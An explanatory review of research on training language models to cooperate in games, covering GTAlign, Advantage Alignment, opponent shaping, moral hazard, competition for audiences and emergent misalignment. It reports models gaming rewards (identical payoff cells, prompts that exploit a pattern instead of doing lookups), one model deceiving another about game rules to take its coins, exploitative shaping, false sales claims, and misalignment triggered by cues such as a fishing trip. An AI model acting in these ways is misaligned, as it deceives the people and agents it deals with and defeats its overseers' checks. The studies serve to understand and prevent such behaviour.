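The models were less consistent when the prompt differed more from the training format. Their choices stayed very similar when sentences about a friend replaced the payoff table. In a story without numbers about two flatmates deciding whether to clean, their choices were closer to random, though the models trained on the norm or on total points still tended to cooperate.

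The models also favored "action3" when the prompt named the prisoner's dilemma and told them to assume its traditional payoffs. But nothing in that prompt showed which move meant cooperate, so the preference can't reflect an understanding of the choice and probably came from the order of the names. The norm-trained model was also very likely to choose "action3" when the prompt mentioned a game but gave no payoffs. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that it may simply have learned to pick the lower number.

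It is also hard to tell how much the training changed the model's preferences, because the untrained model rarely gave a permitted answer to the main prompt. This was still true when the researchers told it to return kindness or to maximise everyone's payoff, so the comparison can't show whether instructions alone would have worked on a model that could follow the format.

### The user as the other player

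*GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats an ordinary conversation as a game between an assistant and its user. The user can ask a vague question or a detailed one. The assistant can answer directly, ask a clarifying question, or answer and add a follow-up question. In the paper's example, a vague question with a direct answer is worth 1 to each player, while a detailed question with an answer and a follow-up is worth 3 to each.

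They call this a prisoner's dilemma, but they also say that both players reach their maximum at 3. If so, neither could gain by leaving that outcome, and the game is closer to a stag hunt. The assistant then has to help the user reach the better equilibrium, but has no temptation to defect once they reach it.

Zhu and colleagues turned to conversation partly because reinforcement learning on small games had gone badly. When they trained a Qwen model with seven billion weights on a sequential prisoner's dilemma, a bargaining game and a signalling game, its rewards varied widely and did not settle. Tennant and colleagues had more stable training, but only after trying several settings and sets of names for the actions. Letters, digits and random strings all worked worse than "action1" and "action2".

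In GTAlign, the model estimates the payoffs itself. Before answering, it writes a short analysis, a table with a value for each player in all six combinations, and a choice based on the table. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, judges the quality of the final answer. The reward combines two scores:

- *User welfare* is 50% answer quality, 20% suitable length and 30% a measure that penalises long reasoning.
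- *Assistant welfare* is 40% answer quality, 20% suitable length, 20% correct format and 20% the quality of the payoff table.

The reward is the square root of the product of the user's and the assistant's scores. If the user's score is 0.9 and the assistant's is 0.4, the reward is 0.6, below their average of 0.65. If either score is zero, the reward is zero, so the model can't make up for a useless answer by doing well on the assistant's side.

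However, the model is prompted during training to choose the action with the highest *sum*. Suppose one action is worth 4 to the assistant and 1 to the user, and another is worth 2.4 to each. The first has the higher sum (5 against 4.8), but the second has the higher square root of the product (2.4 against 2). The action chosen in the model's written analysis can therefore differ from the one that scores highest under the reward formula. The model also found a shortcut during training by giving both players the same value in every cell, so the researchers required the two values to differ.

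Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with PPO on maths problems, writing requests, ambiguous questions, and a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. Averaged over these four tasks, joint welfare was 7.2% higher and answer quality 4.9% higher than with the best alternative method for each task. On three datasets not used in training, the gains were 10.5% for joint welfare and 7.4% for answer quality.

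The joint reward did not always serve the user best. Here are the two welfare scores after training on user welfare alone and after training on the joint reward:

| Task | User's score, user reward | User's score, joint reward | Assistant's score, user reward | Assistant's score, joint reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.378 | 0.417 | 0.519 | 0.611 |
| Writing | 0.472 | 0.465 | 0.664 | 0.753 |
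| Ambiguous questions | 0.735 | 0.656 | 0.500 | 0.816 |
| Harmful and harmless requests | 0.751 | 0.622 | 0.442 | 0.824 |

User welfare was lower with the joint reward on three of the four tasks, though only slightly for writing. The assistant's score was higher, but much of that gain comes from the format. Models trained on user welfare were not rewarded for writing the four required parts, and only 8% to 20% of their answers had the right format, compared with nearly all answers under the joint reward. Format makes up 20% of the assistant's score, so this difference alone adds 0.16 to 0.18 points. That is about half of the assistant's gain on the last two tasks and more than the entire gain on the first two.

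On every task, the joint reward produced better answers than any of the other rewards, including user welfare alone. Three people rated a small sample of answers from 1 to 5. The GTAlign model averaged 4.15, compared with 3.73 for a version trained only by imitation and 3.46 for the original. The raters did not score the model trained on user welfare alone, which would have been the most useful comparison because it could show whether people prefer the joint reward's answers.

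A company can also change the assistant's behaviour after training by editing the payoff table before the model chooses. In one example, adding a cost per token to the user's payoffs made the model answer directly instead of asking a clarifying question. Zhu and colleagues warn that a provider could use this to favour itself over its users. They argue that an explicit table makes such changes easier to audit, but an auditor would need access to more than the final answer, which is all the user normally sees.

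## Training models against each other

In most of the reward experiments so far, the opponent followed a fixed rule, such as tit-for-tat. When two models learn at once, each from its own points, the best move for one depends on what the other has learned. Computer scientists call this multi-agent reinforcement learning. In the 1990s, they found that small neural networks trained this way tend to end up always defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

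*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) tested open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in three games. Ordinary reinforcement learning led the models to greedy play in all three, even though many language models cooperate before any game training.

### Why both players drift towards defection

If two models play the game with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, and each cooperates in 80% of rounds regardless of what happened before, cooperating earns a player 2.4 points on average and defecting earns 3.4. Training therefore makes both models more likely to defect. By the time they cooperate in only 20% of rounds, cooperating earns 0.6 and defecting earns 1.6. Defecting still earns one point more, so the pressure to defect is as strong as before. Average earnings have fallen from 2.6 points a round to 1.4 for both players, even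 though each update improved one player's reply to the partner it had just met.

Crediting a move with points from later rounds helps only if the partner reacts to the move. In this table, cooperating always lowers a player's own score by 1 point, and a partner's cooperation always raises it by 3. Suppose the partner looks only at the last move and is more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection, by a margin *d*. Cooperating now then adds an average of 3*d* points next round. If a point in the next round counts as 0.9 points now, cooperating is worthwhile only when 2.7*d* is more than 1, so *d* has to be above 37 percentage points. In Affonso's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 was well above that threshold and GPT-5 Nano was far below it.

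Even a good reciprocator may not stay one, because two players who nearly always cooperate get little practice at answering a defection.

Tennant and colleagues' model probably learned to defect because training gave its moves no credit for points earned in later rounds. That can't explain Piche and colleagues' result, because they did count later points, with a discount factor of 0.9 or 0.96 per round depending on the game.

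### Three games for two learners

Each game lasts ten rounds. The same LoRA weights play both roles, and the prompt specifies which player the model is. The first game is an iterated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. The prompt leaves out the game's name and labels the moves A and B.

In the second game, Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls without exchanging messages. Each kind of item is worth either 1 or 10 points to a player, and both players can see all the values. Each player proposes how many items to keep. If the proposals fit within the supply, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, the game divides the items in proportion to the proposals. With ten books available, a player who asks for 10 against a partner who asks for 5 gets two thirds of them. Every pair of legal proposals therefore produces a score to learn from, whereas in Deal or No Deal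 a mismatch earned both players nothing.

The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds messages and private information. Each player gets a hand of rock, paper or scissors that the other can't see. The players split ten coins, each worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message and then proposes how many coins to keep. Both see each other's hands and proposals before the next round.

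| | Player with the winning hand | Player with the losing hand |
|---|---|---|
| Losing hand asks for no coins | 100 | 0 |
| Both ask for all ten coins | 50 | 5 |

A player with the losing hand can give up 5 points to give the other player 50 more. The hands change from round to round, so two players who always do this average 50 points each, compared with 27.5 if both always ask for everything. A player who kept the 5 points would lose 22.5 points on average in every later round if the partner never forgave it. By that calculation, cooperation is worthwhile for any δ above about 0.18.

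The models became greedy anyway. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them at first earned more than two defectors would, then drifted down to that level. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before falling to its level, while the Llama and Gemma models started low and went straight to that level. In Split No-Comm, the trained models requested the maximum of every item, including those worth little to them. In Trust-and-Split, they reported their hands truthfully and then requested all the coins.

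### Replacing the value estimate with a group of games

The score predictions that PPO relies on have often been unstable in language models. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) avoids these predictions by producing several answers to the same prompt and comparing each with the rest. But branching into several answers at every turn of a ten-round conversation would make the number of games grow exponentially.

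Piche and colleagues instead play a group of complete games that share one random seed. Every game in the group has the same sequence of hands or item values, so differences in points come from what the players did. The advantage of a move is the discounted total of points its player earned from that round onwards, minus the average of the same total in the group's other games. Suppose player 1's totals from round three onwards are 30, 24, 20 and 22 in a group of four games. The average of the last three is 22, so player 1's round-three move in the first game has an advantage of 8.

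This comparison takes little compute, but it is rough because the games have different histories by round three. A player facing a hostile partner in one game gets compared with players who aren't.

### Advantage Alignment

Some researchers respond to the drift with opponent shaping, training a model to account for how its moves will change what the other player learns. Small networks trained with an early version from 2018, called LOLA, learned to play tit-for-tat. The computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of weights, which is too much for language models. Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, a successor that needs less computation and only changes how much credit each move gets.

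Let A₁(*t*) be player 1's advantage in round *t* and A₂(*t*) player 2's. The ordinary update credits player 1's move with A₁(*t*). The new credit is

A₁(*t*) + β × γ × A₂(*t*) × S(*t*)

where S(*t*) is the discounted sum of player 1's advantages in earlier rounds. The discount γ (gamma) works like δ but looks backwards, so older advantages count less, and β (beta) sets the strength of the added term. With β at zero, the ordinary update returns.

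If S is positive, the earlier rounds went well for player 1, and the term rewards moves that help player 2. Player 2 then gets a higher reward following its earlier behavior, which makes it more likely to learn that behavior. If S is negative, the earlier rounds went badly for player 1, and the term rewards moves that hurt player 2.

A three-round example with the 3, 0, 4, 1 table shows how this works. To keep the arithmetic short, a player's advantage in each round is their points from that round minus 2, the average of the four payoffs. Mutual cooperation then gives each player an advantage of 1. When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector has an advantage of 2 and the cooperator has −2. The example uses β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, as Piche and colleagues did for their prisoner's dilemma, and assumes that player 2 cooperates in the current round.

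| Round | Earlier rounds | Credit for cooperating | Credit for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | Both cooperated | 1.41 | 1.19 |
| 3 | Both cooperated twice | 1.77 | 0.46 |
| 2 | Player 2 defected on a cooperator | 0.19 | 3.62 |
| 3 | Player 2 defected on a cooperator twice | −0.54 | 5.08 |

In round three, after two rounds of mutual cooperation, S is 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.71, and multiplying it by β and γ gives a multiplier of about 0.77. Cooperating gives player 2 an advantage of 1, so cooperating gets a credit of 1 + 0.77 = 1.77. Defecting gives player 2 an advantage of −2, so defecting gets 2 − 2 × 0.77 = 0.46. If player 2 has instead defected twice, S is −3.42 and the multiplier is about −1.54. Cooperating then gets 1 − 1.54 = −0.54, and defecting gets 2 + 2 × 1.54 = 5.08. The ordinary update would give cooperating 1 and defecting 2 in every row.

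S is zero in the first round, so the term does not reward cooperating then. Any credit for that move must come from the later points it brings, which the real advantages include but this simplified example leaves out.

S also measures how well player 1 did, but not why. If player 1 exploited a cooperator in the first two rounds, S is 3.42. Cooperating in round three then gets 2.54, while defecting gets −1.08. The update pushes player 1 to cooperate after exploiting the other player, which may be welcome, but nobody chose it as a moral rule.

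If β, the strength of the term, is too small, the models still become greedy. If it is too large, a model can increase its credit by making its own advantages negative and then hurting the other player, since the product of two negative numbers is positive. Piche and colleagues tried values of 0.5, 1 and 2 and, for each game, kept the smallest that reliably moved the models away from greedy play, which was 2 for Trust-and-Split.

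They also kept old versions of the model and used one as the opponent in about half the games, because a model that plays only against its current self can get stuck in mutual defection. Three test runs that used old opponents but not the added term failed to learn cooperation.

### Play against friendly and greedy partners

In the prisoner's dilemma, the Advantage Alignment model learned tit-for-tat. It cooperated with copies of itself and with a program that always cooperated, and it defected after a defection. Against a program that always defected, it lost only the first round.

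In Split No-Comm, the trained model earned about 86% of what full cooperation would have earned, and lost little against a program that asked for everything. An early version of the paper compares the model's strategy to one that never forgives, but in a sample game from a later version, the model defects for two rounds after a defection and then cooperates again. The model may forgive only in some games.

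No simple program can play Trust-and-Split, because players have to understand messages. For comparison, the researchers trained some models with their own points as the reward, which made them greedy, and others with the sum of both players' points. Tennant and colleagues used this second reward, called utilitarian, as a moral rule. Two utilitarian models earned the maximum together, but they kept giving coins away when playing against a greedy model. Under the payoffs above, a player who always gives averages 25 points against one who always takes, while the taker averages 52.5. The Advantage Alignment model cooperated with the utilitarian models and with itself, and almost always defected against the greedy ones.

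In one sample game, the trained model's partner asked for all ten coins with the losing hand, and the model did the same in the next round. It went back to asking for none after its partner did.

A harder test is to train a new learner against the model and see whether it finds a way to exploit it. Piche and colleagues first trained a Qwen model with seven billion weights against GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model whose weights stayed fixed. After about 150 training steps, the Qwen model's points rose and GPT-5 nano's fell. The Qwen model had learned to misstate which hand beats which, claim the winning role, and ask for the coins, and GPT-5 nano went along with it. This was a single run, because access to GPT-5 nano cost about $300, but the same trick worked on GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model. In the published example, GPT-OSS-120B reasoned about arithmetic and did not question the claim.

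New learners ended up cooperating when trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment model. This is strong support for the method, though the researchers used only the six trained models that had learned to cooperate as opponents. Two of the eight Trust-and-Split runs had ended in constant defection, as had two Split No-Comm runs. In the runs that did badly, the software that generated answers and the software that trained on them assigned increasingly different probabilities to the same answers. The updates got worse, and the models began to break the required format.

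A trainer who uses this method also needs the other player's rewards to calculate A₂. In self-play, the same program scores both sides, so the trainer already has them. They would be harder to get in a negotiation with another company's agent, because perhaps nobody outside that company knows what the agent values. The trained model doesn't need these rewards after training. The experiments also cover only two players, so they don't show how to respond to one defector in a group without hurting everyone else.

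The extra term costs almost nothing to compute. Training on Trust-and-Split took about 48 hours on one graphics processor with or without it.

### Steering another learner

A player can also influence what another player learns in order to exploit it. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained Gemma-2-2b-it on the 3, 0, 4, 1 payoff table, the same small model and table that Tennant and colleagues used. Two of the three researchers had also worked on that earlier paper. They had to write their own version of PPO because the standard one in the TRL library treats each answer as a separate episode. This supports the suspicion that moves in the earlier experiment got no credit for their effect on later rounds.

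ShapeLLM pairs an ordinary learner with a "shaper" that learns on a slower schedule. The ordinary learner updates its weights after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper updates only after five episodes, so its score includes the effect of its moves on the other learner's updates. Its prompt gives the last pair of moves and a running count of each outcome, such as how often both players have cooperated. Unlike Advantage Alignment, the method needs only the moves, not the other player's payoffs.

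These are the average points per round after training:

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Ordinary learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper got almost the full temptation payoff while its partner kept cooperating. Both cooperated often at first. The shaper then sharply reduced its cooperation, held it at a level that kept the partner cooperating, and finally reduced it to almost nothing. It did about as well against partners that began by cooperating 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. A player given a longer record of the current episode, but not the slower schedule, gained no advantage in this game.

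The partner could have raised its earnings from 0.10 to about 1 by defecting. It may have defected too rarely by then to learn this. The tests measured play after a fixed amount of training, so they don't show whether the exploitation would last against a partner that kept learning.

In the stag hunt, the shaper had nothing to gain by exploiting the other player, and its influence helped both. Nine in ten pairs of ordinary learners had settled on hunting hare, but every pair with a shaper hunted stag.

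In the prisoner's dilemma in the last row of the table, the shaper got 6 points for mutual cooperation instead of 3. The partner's payoffs stayed the same, so it still had a reason to defect, yet both players learned to cooperate. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' points did not work as well, because the shaper learned to cooperate while the partner defected. The shaper's cooperation raises the sum by 2 whatever the partner does, so it had little need to stop the defection.

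These experiments used one small model that answered with a single token, and any token other than a permitted letter counted as invalid. They suggest that if a cooperative agent keeps learning from its encounters, a partner with no access to its weights can lead it into a bad habit. A trainer could guard against this by freezing the agent's weights after training or by including shapers among its practice partners, but Garcia Segura and colleagues tested neither.

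### Paying to help a teammate

Players in a matrix game can see each other's moves, but much useful work is harder to observe. An agent that checks a colleague's plan spends its own time, mostly for the colleague's benefit. Economists call it moral hazard when people skimp on effort that others can't see. Malenfant (2026) turned this problem into a text game in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*.

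Two agents each have a case with several options of known value. One option in each case is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. An agent can spend its turn on a local question worth 0.35 points, or give up 0.10 points to look up the other's unsafe option and post a warning. Each agent then chooses an option. Choosing the most valuable safe one earns 0.15, and if both agents do so, each gets another 0.50.

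Whether this game is a social dilemma depends on the penalty for a lookup. If both agents look things up, each gets 0.65 minus the penalty. An agent that does the local question while its partner does the lookup gets 0.50. If neither looks anything up, each gets 0.35, assuming that an agent without a warning chooses wrongly. With a penalty of 0.10, each agent gets 0.55 when both do lookups and would get only 0.50 by stopping, so the game is a stag hunt. With a penalty between 0.15 and 0.30, it is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 0.30, the two agents do better if neither looks anything up.

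Malenfant compared several ways to improve play, but only some of them change a model's weights:

| Method | What changes | What it aims for |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Weights | Copying scripted games with a lookup, a warning and a safe choice |
| RLOO, a form of reinforcement learning | Weights | Well-formed reasons and the scripted target action |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then RLOO | Weights | Both of the above, in order |
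| GEPA | Prompt | The game's score |
| CREDIT | Prompt | Lookups that improve the result |

No model in the study was fine-tuned on the game's payoffs. The two methods that use the game's results only rewrite instructions, so their success is not evidence of what a model would learn from fine-tuning on those results.

Training the models' weights helped some models more than others. After supervised fine-tuning, SmolLM3-3B's team success rose from 0.9% to 64.7%. Qwen3-0.6B learned to look up the other agent's hazard, doing so in 74.5% of opportunities, up from 0.4%, but it passed on the information in only 6% of them and the team almost never succeeded. OLMo-7B already looked things up often, and the combination of both methods taught it to pass on what it found, raising team success from 1.2% to 38.8%. For Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model, supervised fine-tuning did not change team success.

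When only the result counts, GEPA can produce prompts that rely on a pattern in the game instead of lookups. Its prompts raised the success rate of Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, from 22.2% to 100%, while the lookup rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In the main version of the game, the most valuable option was always the unsafe one, and the new prompts told the model to pick the second most valuable. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed that pattern and to 0% when he reversed it.

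CREDIT is designed to prevent this by using sets of matched games. The visible text is identical within a set, but the unsafe options differ, so no rule based on the text can solve every game. The program replays each game with and without the lookup, and gives credit only if the lookup leads to a better result in every version. With prompts chosen this way, Muse always looked up the hazard and always succeeded under all three patterns. CREDIT is also the only method Malenfant extended to other small games, which involved coordination, signalling, reciprocity and preserving a resource. Matched games would be just as easy to put into a fine-tuning set, where they would stop a model from learning the same shortcut, but nobody has tested that here.

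### Competing for an audience

In a market, the reward often comes from a third party who chooses between competitors. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to win over customers, voters and social media users. The title refers to an essay about how competition can leave everyone worse off.

For each task, a model received a real product description, candidate biography or news article and wrote two competing messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different personalities, who explained their thoughts and chose a message. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the message the majority chose and the reasoning behind it, and discarded the other message. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's thoughts. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

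This is filtered imitation, like the recorded play in Deal or No Deal, with an audience doing the filtering. The competitors are all copies of the same model, so none learns to respond to a rival's strategy. The experiment shows what a model learns when messages are selected only for winning.

The table gives results for the text feedback version. The second column shows the trained model's win rate against the original, in percentage points above 50%. The last two columns show how often GPT-4o, as judge, found false product claims in the sales messages or disinformation in the others.

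| Model and task | Extra wins | Problem rate before | Problem rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, sales | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The models invented details even though they were instructed to stay truthful. In one pitch for a watch case, a model claimed the case was made of silicone, which the product description never mentioned. In a post about a bombing, a model raised the death toll from at least 78 to 80. Populist language also became more common in the election messages, as did encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media.

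The 188.6% rise in social media disinformation reported in El and Zou's abstract is correct for Qwen and amounts to about three more posts in every hundred. Llama's disinformation fell. Some of the abstract's other pairs of figures combine results from different runs. For example, it lists a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. When Llama was trained only on winning messages, sales rose by 6.3% and false claims by 5.7%. The 14% rise comes from the text feedback version.

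The gains carried over to people, at least in sales. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

It is less certain that competition caused the false claims. After Qwen trained only on winning sales messages, its messages won almost no extra customers, but its rate of false claims rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. Fine-tuning a model on its own writing might make it produce more false claims even if the messages weren't chosen for winning. The main experiments don't include a comparison model trained on randomly chosen messages, which would help separate the two causes.

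The reward also left out harm to other people, as the two shops' payoffs did in the price cartel. A seller is rewarded for a false claim that wins a sale, even if the customer is later disappointed. Making the two sellers cooperate with each other wouldn't fix this. A trainer would have to check each message against its source before letting the audience choose, or subtract points for every claim the source doesn't support.

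## Testing whether cooperation carries over

A model that cooperates in the games it trained on may have learned only to favour a particular answer. A trainer can check by testing it in situations that are less and less like the training data. Each test the model passes rules out a simpler explanation for its cooperation. The tests closest to the training data take less work, so it makes sense to run them first and fix any failures before moving on.

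### Six tests in order of distance

| Test | What stays the same | What a pass rules out |
|---|---|---|
| New payoffs | Game, labels and format | The model memorised answers to particular tables |
| Swapped labels and order | Game and payoffs | It prefers a name or a position |
| New stories | The players' incentives | It responds only to payoff tables |
| New opponents | Game and format | Its habit works only with the training partners |
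| New games | Choices with numerical scores | It learned a rule for one game |
| Tasks that are not games | Only the general aim | It cooperates only when it is playing a game |

Testing a model with new payoffs is useful only if they change which move is right. When they did, Tennant and colleagues' utilitarian model kept cooperating, which showed that its cooperation was a fixed habit.

A trainer who swaps the labels should report the results for each labelling separately, because a model that always picks the same name averages 50% cooperation across the two, which looks like indecision.

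New stories should include some without numbers, because stated payoffs can push models towards the selfish equilibrium, and some where the decent choice leaves the player worse off. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) studies games in which ethical norms conflict with the players' incentives. Results should also specify whether a cooperation rate counts pairs or individual players. *The Multi-Agent Minefield*, a post on the LessWrong forum, reports that two copies of a model both cooperated in 44% of prisoner's dilemma stories. Two players who chose at random would both cooperate in 25%. If the copies chose independently and at the same rate, each cooperated about 66% of the time.

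New opponents should include defectors, reciprocators and models from other developers, since play between copies can hide both private conventions and unconditional cooperation.

Deciding whether a test game differs enough from the training game takes judgement. *MoralReason* objects that Tennant and colleagues' test games were so similar to their training game that good results hardly prove generalisation. Trainers can respond by using a series of different games, but this can backfire. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) took agents through progressively more complex games and found that their payoffs in a public goods game with punishment fell by 27.4%. Payoffs can fall because players contribute less or because they spend more on punishing each other, so recording contributions and punishments separately would help explain a drop.

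The last test uses tasks with no payoff table, such as Sugarscape trades, car dilemmas and price-setting. In each of these, something other than a cooperative disposition could explain part of the result. Comparison models are the main way to rule out such explanations.

### Four comparison models

Suppose a trainer counts harmful actions in 100 tasks and gets these invented results:

| Model | Harmful actions per 100 tasks |
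|---|---|
| Untrained | 30 |
| Untrained, with written instructions to cooperate | 21 |
| Trained on unrelated data | 26 |
| Trained on the same games to earn its own points | 24 |
| Trained on the same games to cooperate | 20 |

The cooperative model takes 10 fewer harmful actions than the untrained model. But training on unrelated data is enough to remove four, which can happen if fine-tuning makes a model more cautious or worse at carrying out plans, including harmful ones. Training on the games with a selfish target removes two more, perhaps because the model has practised reasoning about other players. Only the remaining four depend on the cooperative target. Written instructions achieve almost as much as the training and use hardly any resources.

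The comparison with the selfish model is essential but risky to use alone. If the selfish model took 34 harmful actions, while the cooperative model and the model trained on unrelated data each took 26, the gap of eight would come entirely from selfish training making the model more harmful.

Published experiments rarely include all four comparisons. Lu and colleagues' jailbreak test, for example, lacked the selfish one.

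### From numerical games to harmful actions

*Pedagogical Games*, a paper listed for ICML 2026, provides the most direct evidence that game training can affect other tasks. The researchers fine-tuned a language model only on numerical games, with no moral language, and rewarded it according to explicit moral rules. The model then took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in interactive environments unrelated to the games. This happened only when the training used iterated public goods games, not pairwise reciprocity games. The complexity of the environment also had to match the model's capability.

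Only the abstract is available, and it leaves out the models, the test environments, the number of runs and the comparisons. According to the abstract, these answers are preliminary. "Up to" means that 35% is the best result, so the typical one may be much smaller. Depending on the starting rate, a 35% reduction could be a fall from 20 harmful actions per hundred to 13, or from 2 to 1.3, which would take far more trials to detect.

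It would be useful to know why group games worked and pairwise games didn't. One guess is that a model in a pairwise game can earn its reward by copying the other player's last move. A group has no single partner to copy, so the model may have to learn something about how its moves affect everyone.

### Why narrow training might spread at all

Most of the evidence that training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour on other tasks concerns bad behaviour. Researchers who fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They named this effect emergent misalignment.

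In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained separate copies of GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers. The copies trained on incorrect answers became broadly misaligned, while those trained on correct answers did not. A copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on o3-mini, even without bad examples to copy.

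The researchers then looked for the cause inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features. A feature they call the "toxic persona" was more active in the misaligned copies. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the trained copies. If this explanation is right, a model can learn to give bad car advice by becoming more like a type of character it learned from its training text, and that character also behaves badly in other situations. Training on cooperative moves might similarly strengthen the model's representation of a considerate person.

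In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona explanation. They used the model's internal activity before any harmful training to measure how far 822 test prompts were from the harmful training data. The closer a prompt was to the average training prompt, the more harmful the trained model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only told to play an evil character did not show this pattern. Switching the format of the training data between advice and code, while keeping the content the same, cut the effect by about half.

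The correlation appears to rest on averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, taken at whichever layer of the model gave the best result, so it would predict single answers less well. Trainers can still use it to measure how far a test is from the training data instead of guessing. It also gives them a reason to expect little from bare payoff tables, which are probably far from most requests an assistant receives.

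### Whether good examples spread too

Evidence that training on bad examples worsens a model's general behaviour doesn't establish that good examples improve it. A model that already gives good advice has little to learn from more of it, whereas bad advice conflicts with its usual behaviour and forces a larger change. Wang and colleagues found no misalignment after training on correct answers, but the original GPT-4o was already unlikely to give malicious answers, so their test had little room to show an improvement. They also found that 200 good examples could reverse the damage from training on insecure code, which shows that good examples can restore earlier behaviour. Creating new behaviour may be much harder.

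A move in a payoff table is also more ambiguous than dangerous medical advice. Choosing "action1" could be an act of kindness, prudence or price-fixing, so training on it is less likely to push the model toward any particular character.

The best evidence that good behaviour spreads comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations about health and rewarded the model for beneficial behaviour in them. They trained a comparison model for the same computing time on the usual data alone. The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by an average of 11.3 percentage points. On a test of whether models cheat when given impossible programming tasks, it scored 0.40 and the comparison model scored 0.14 (higher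 is better).

This is encouraging for narrow training in general, but only indirectly for games. The conversations were realistic, and the rewards favoured traits such as honesty, which are much the same in medicine and programming. Choosing a number in a public goods game has far less in common with either. The comparison model also didn't train on the same health conversations with a different reward, so part of the gain could come from the conversations themselves. The reported error bars cover variation between test samples, but not between training runs.

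### When behaviour stays tied to its training context

A trained behaviour can spread to new subjects and still depend on cues from the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip.

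Mixing insecure code with ordinary chat data had a larger effect of the same kind. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 22.3% when the model was instructed to answer in a code template like the one in the training data.

Cooperation could depend on cues in the same way. A model might cooperate when a prompt mentions points, rounds or "the other player", and otherwise behave as it did before training. Or, if the training data contains many defections, game-like wording might make it behave worse. To check, a trainer can give the model each ordinary task twice, once without such cues and once with them. If the model behaved very differently on the two versions, that would show that its behaviour depends on the cues.

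### Moral training under pressure from a persona

Prompts can also work against a trained behaviour. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, tested models trained on moral rewards in the iterated prisoner's dilemma by giving them personas that favoured selfish or unethical conduct. The five kinds of pressure were a pragmatic argument against moral rules, a claim of expert authority, a fictional role, an argument that reverses right and wrong, and a direct instruction to ignore ethics.

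Singh trained Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B against tit-for-tat with three kinds of reward. The first was the game's own points. The second added a reward for moral moves, following Tennant and colleagues. The third added a reward for moral reasoning instead of moral moves. For this reward, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each written explanation from 0 to 4, based on whether the reasoning was sound and consistent with a duty-based morality, whether it supported the chosen move, and whether the model was gaming the task.

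The test used 30 short stories about matters such as corruption, loyalty and whistleblowing, each with four possible actions. Singh's team had rated every action for harm, deception, manipulation, selfishness and unfairness, on a scale where lower is better. These are the results for the largest model:

| Training of Gemma-2-27B | Score without pressure | Average rise under pressure |
|---|---|---|
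| None | 0.048 | 0.162 |
| Own points | 0.046 | 0.153 |
| Own points and moral moves | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Own points and moral reasoning | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Both moral rewards therefore made the model much harder to corrupt, while rewarding it for its own points had almost no effect. The 9B model showed the same pattern, but for Llama the differences were too small to be sure of.

Singh repeated the test on Gemma-2-27B with 205 stories and five training runs per condition, adding personas to a quarter of the training episodes. Under pressure, scores rose by 0.030 in models trained with the reasoning reward, 0.045 in models trained with the reward for moral moves, and 0.175 in the untrained model. Models trained on random rewards with the same exposure to personas rose by 0.168, about as much as the untrained model, so exposure to the personas was not enough to prevent the increase.

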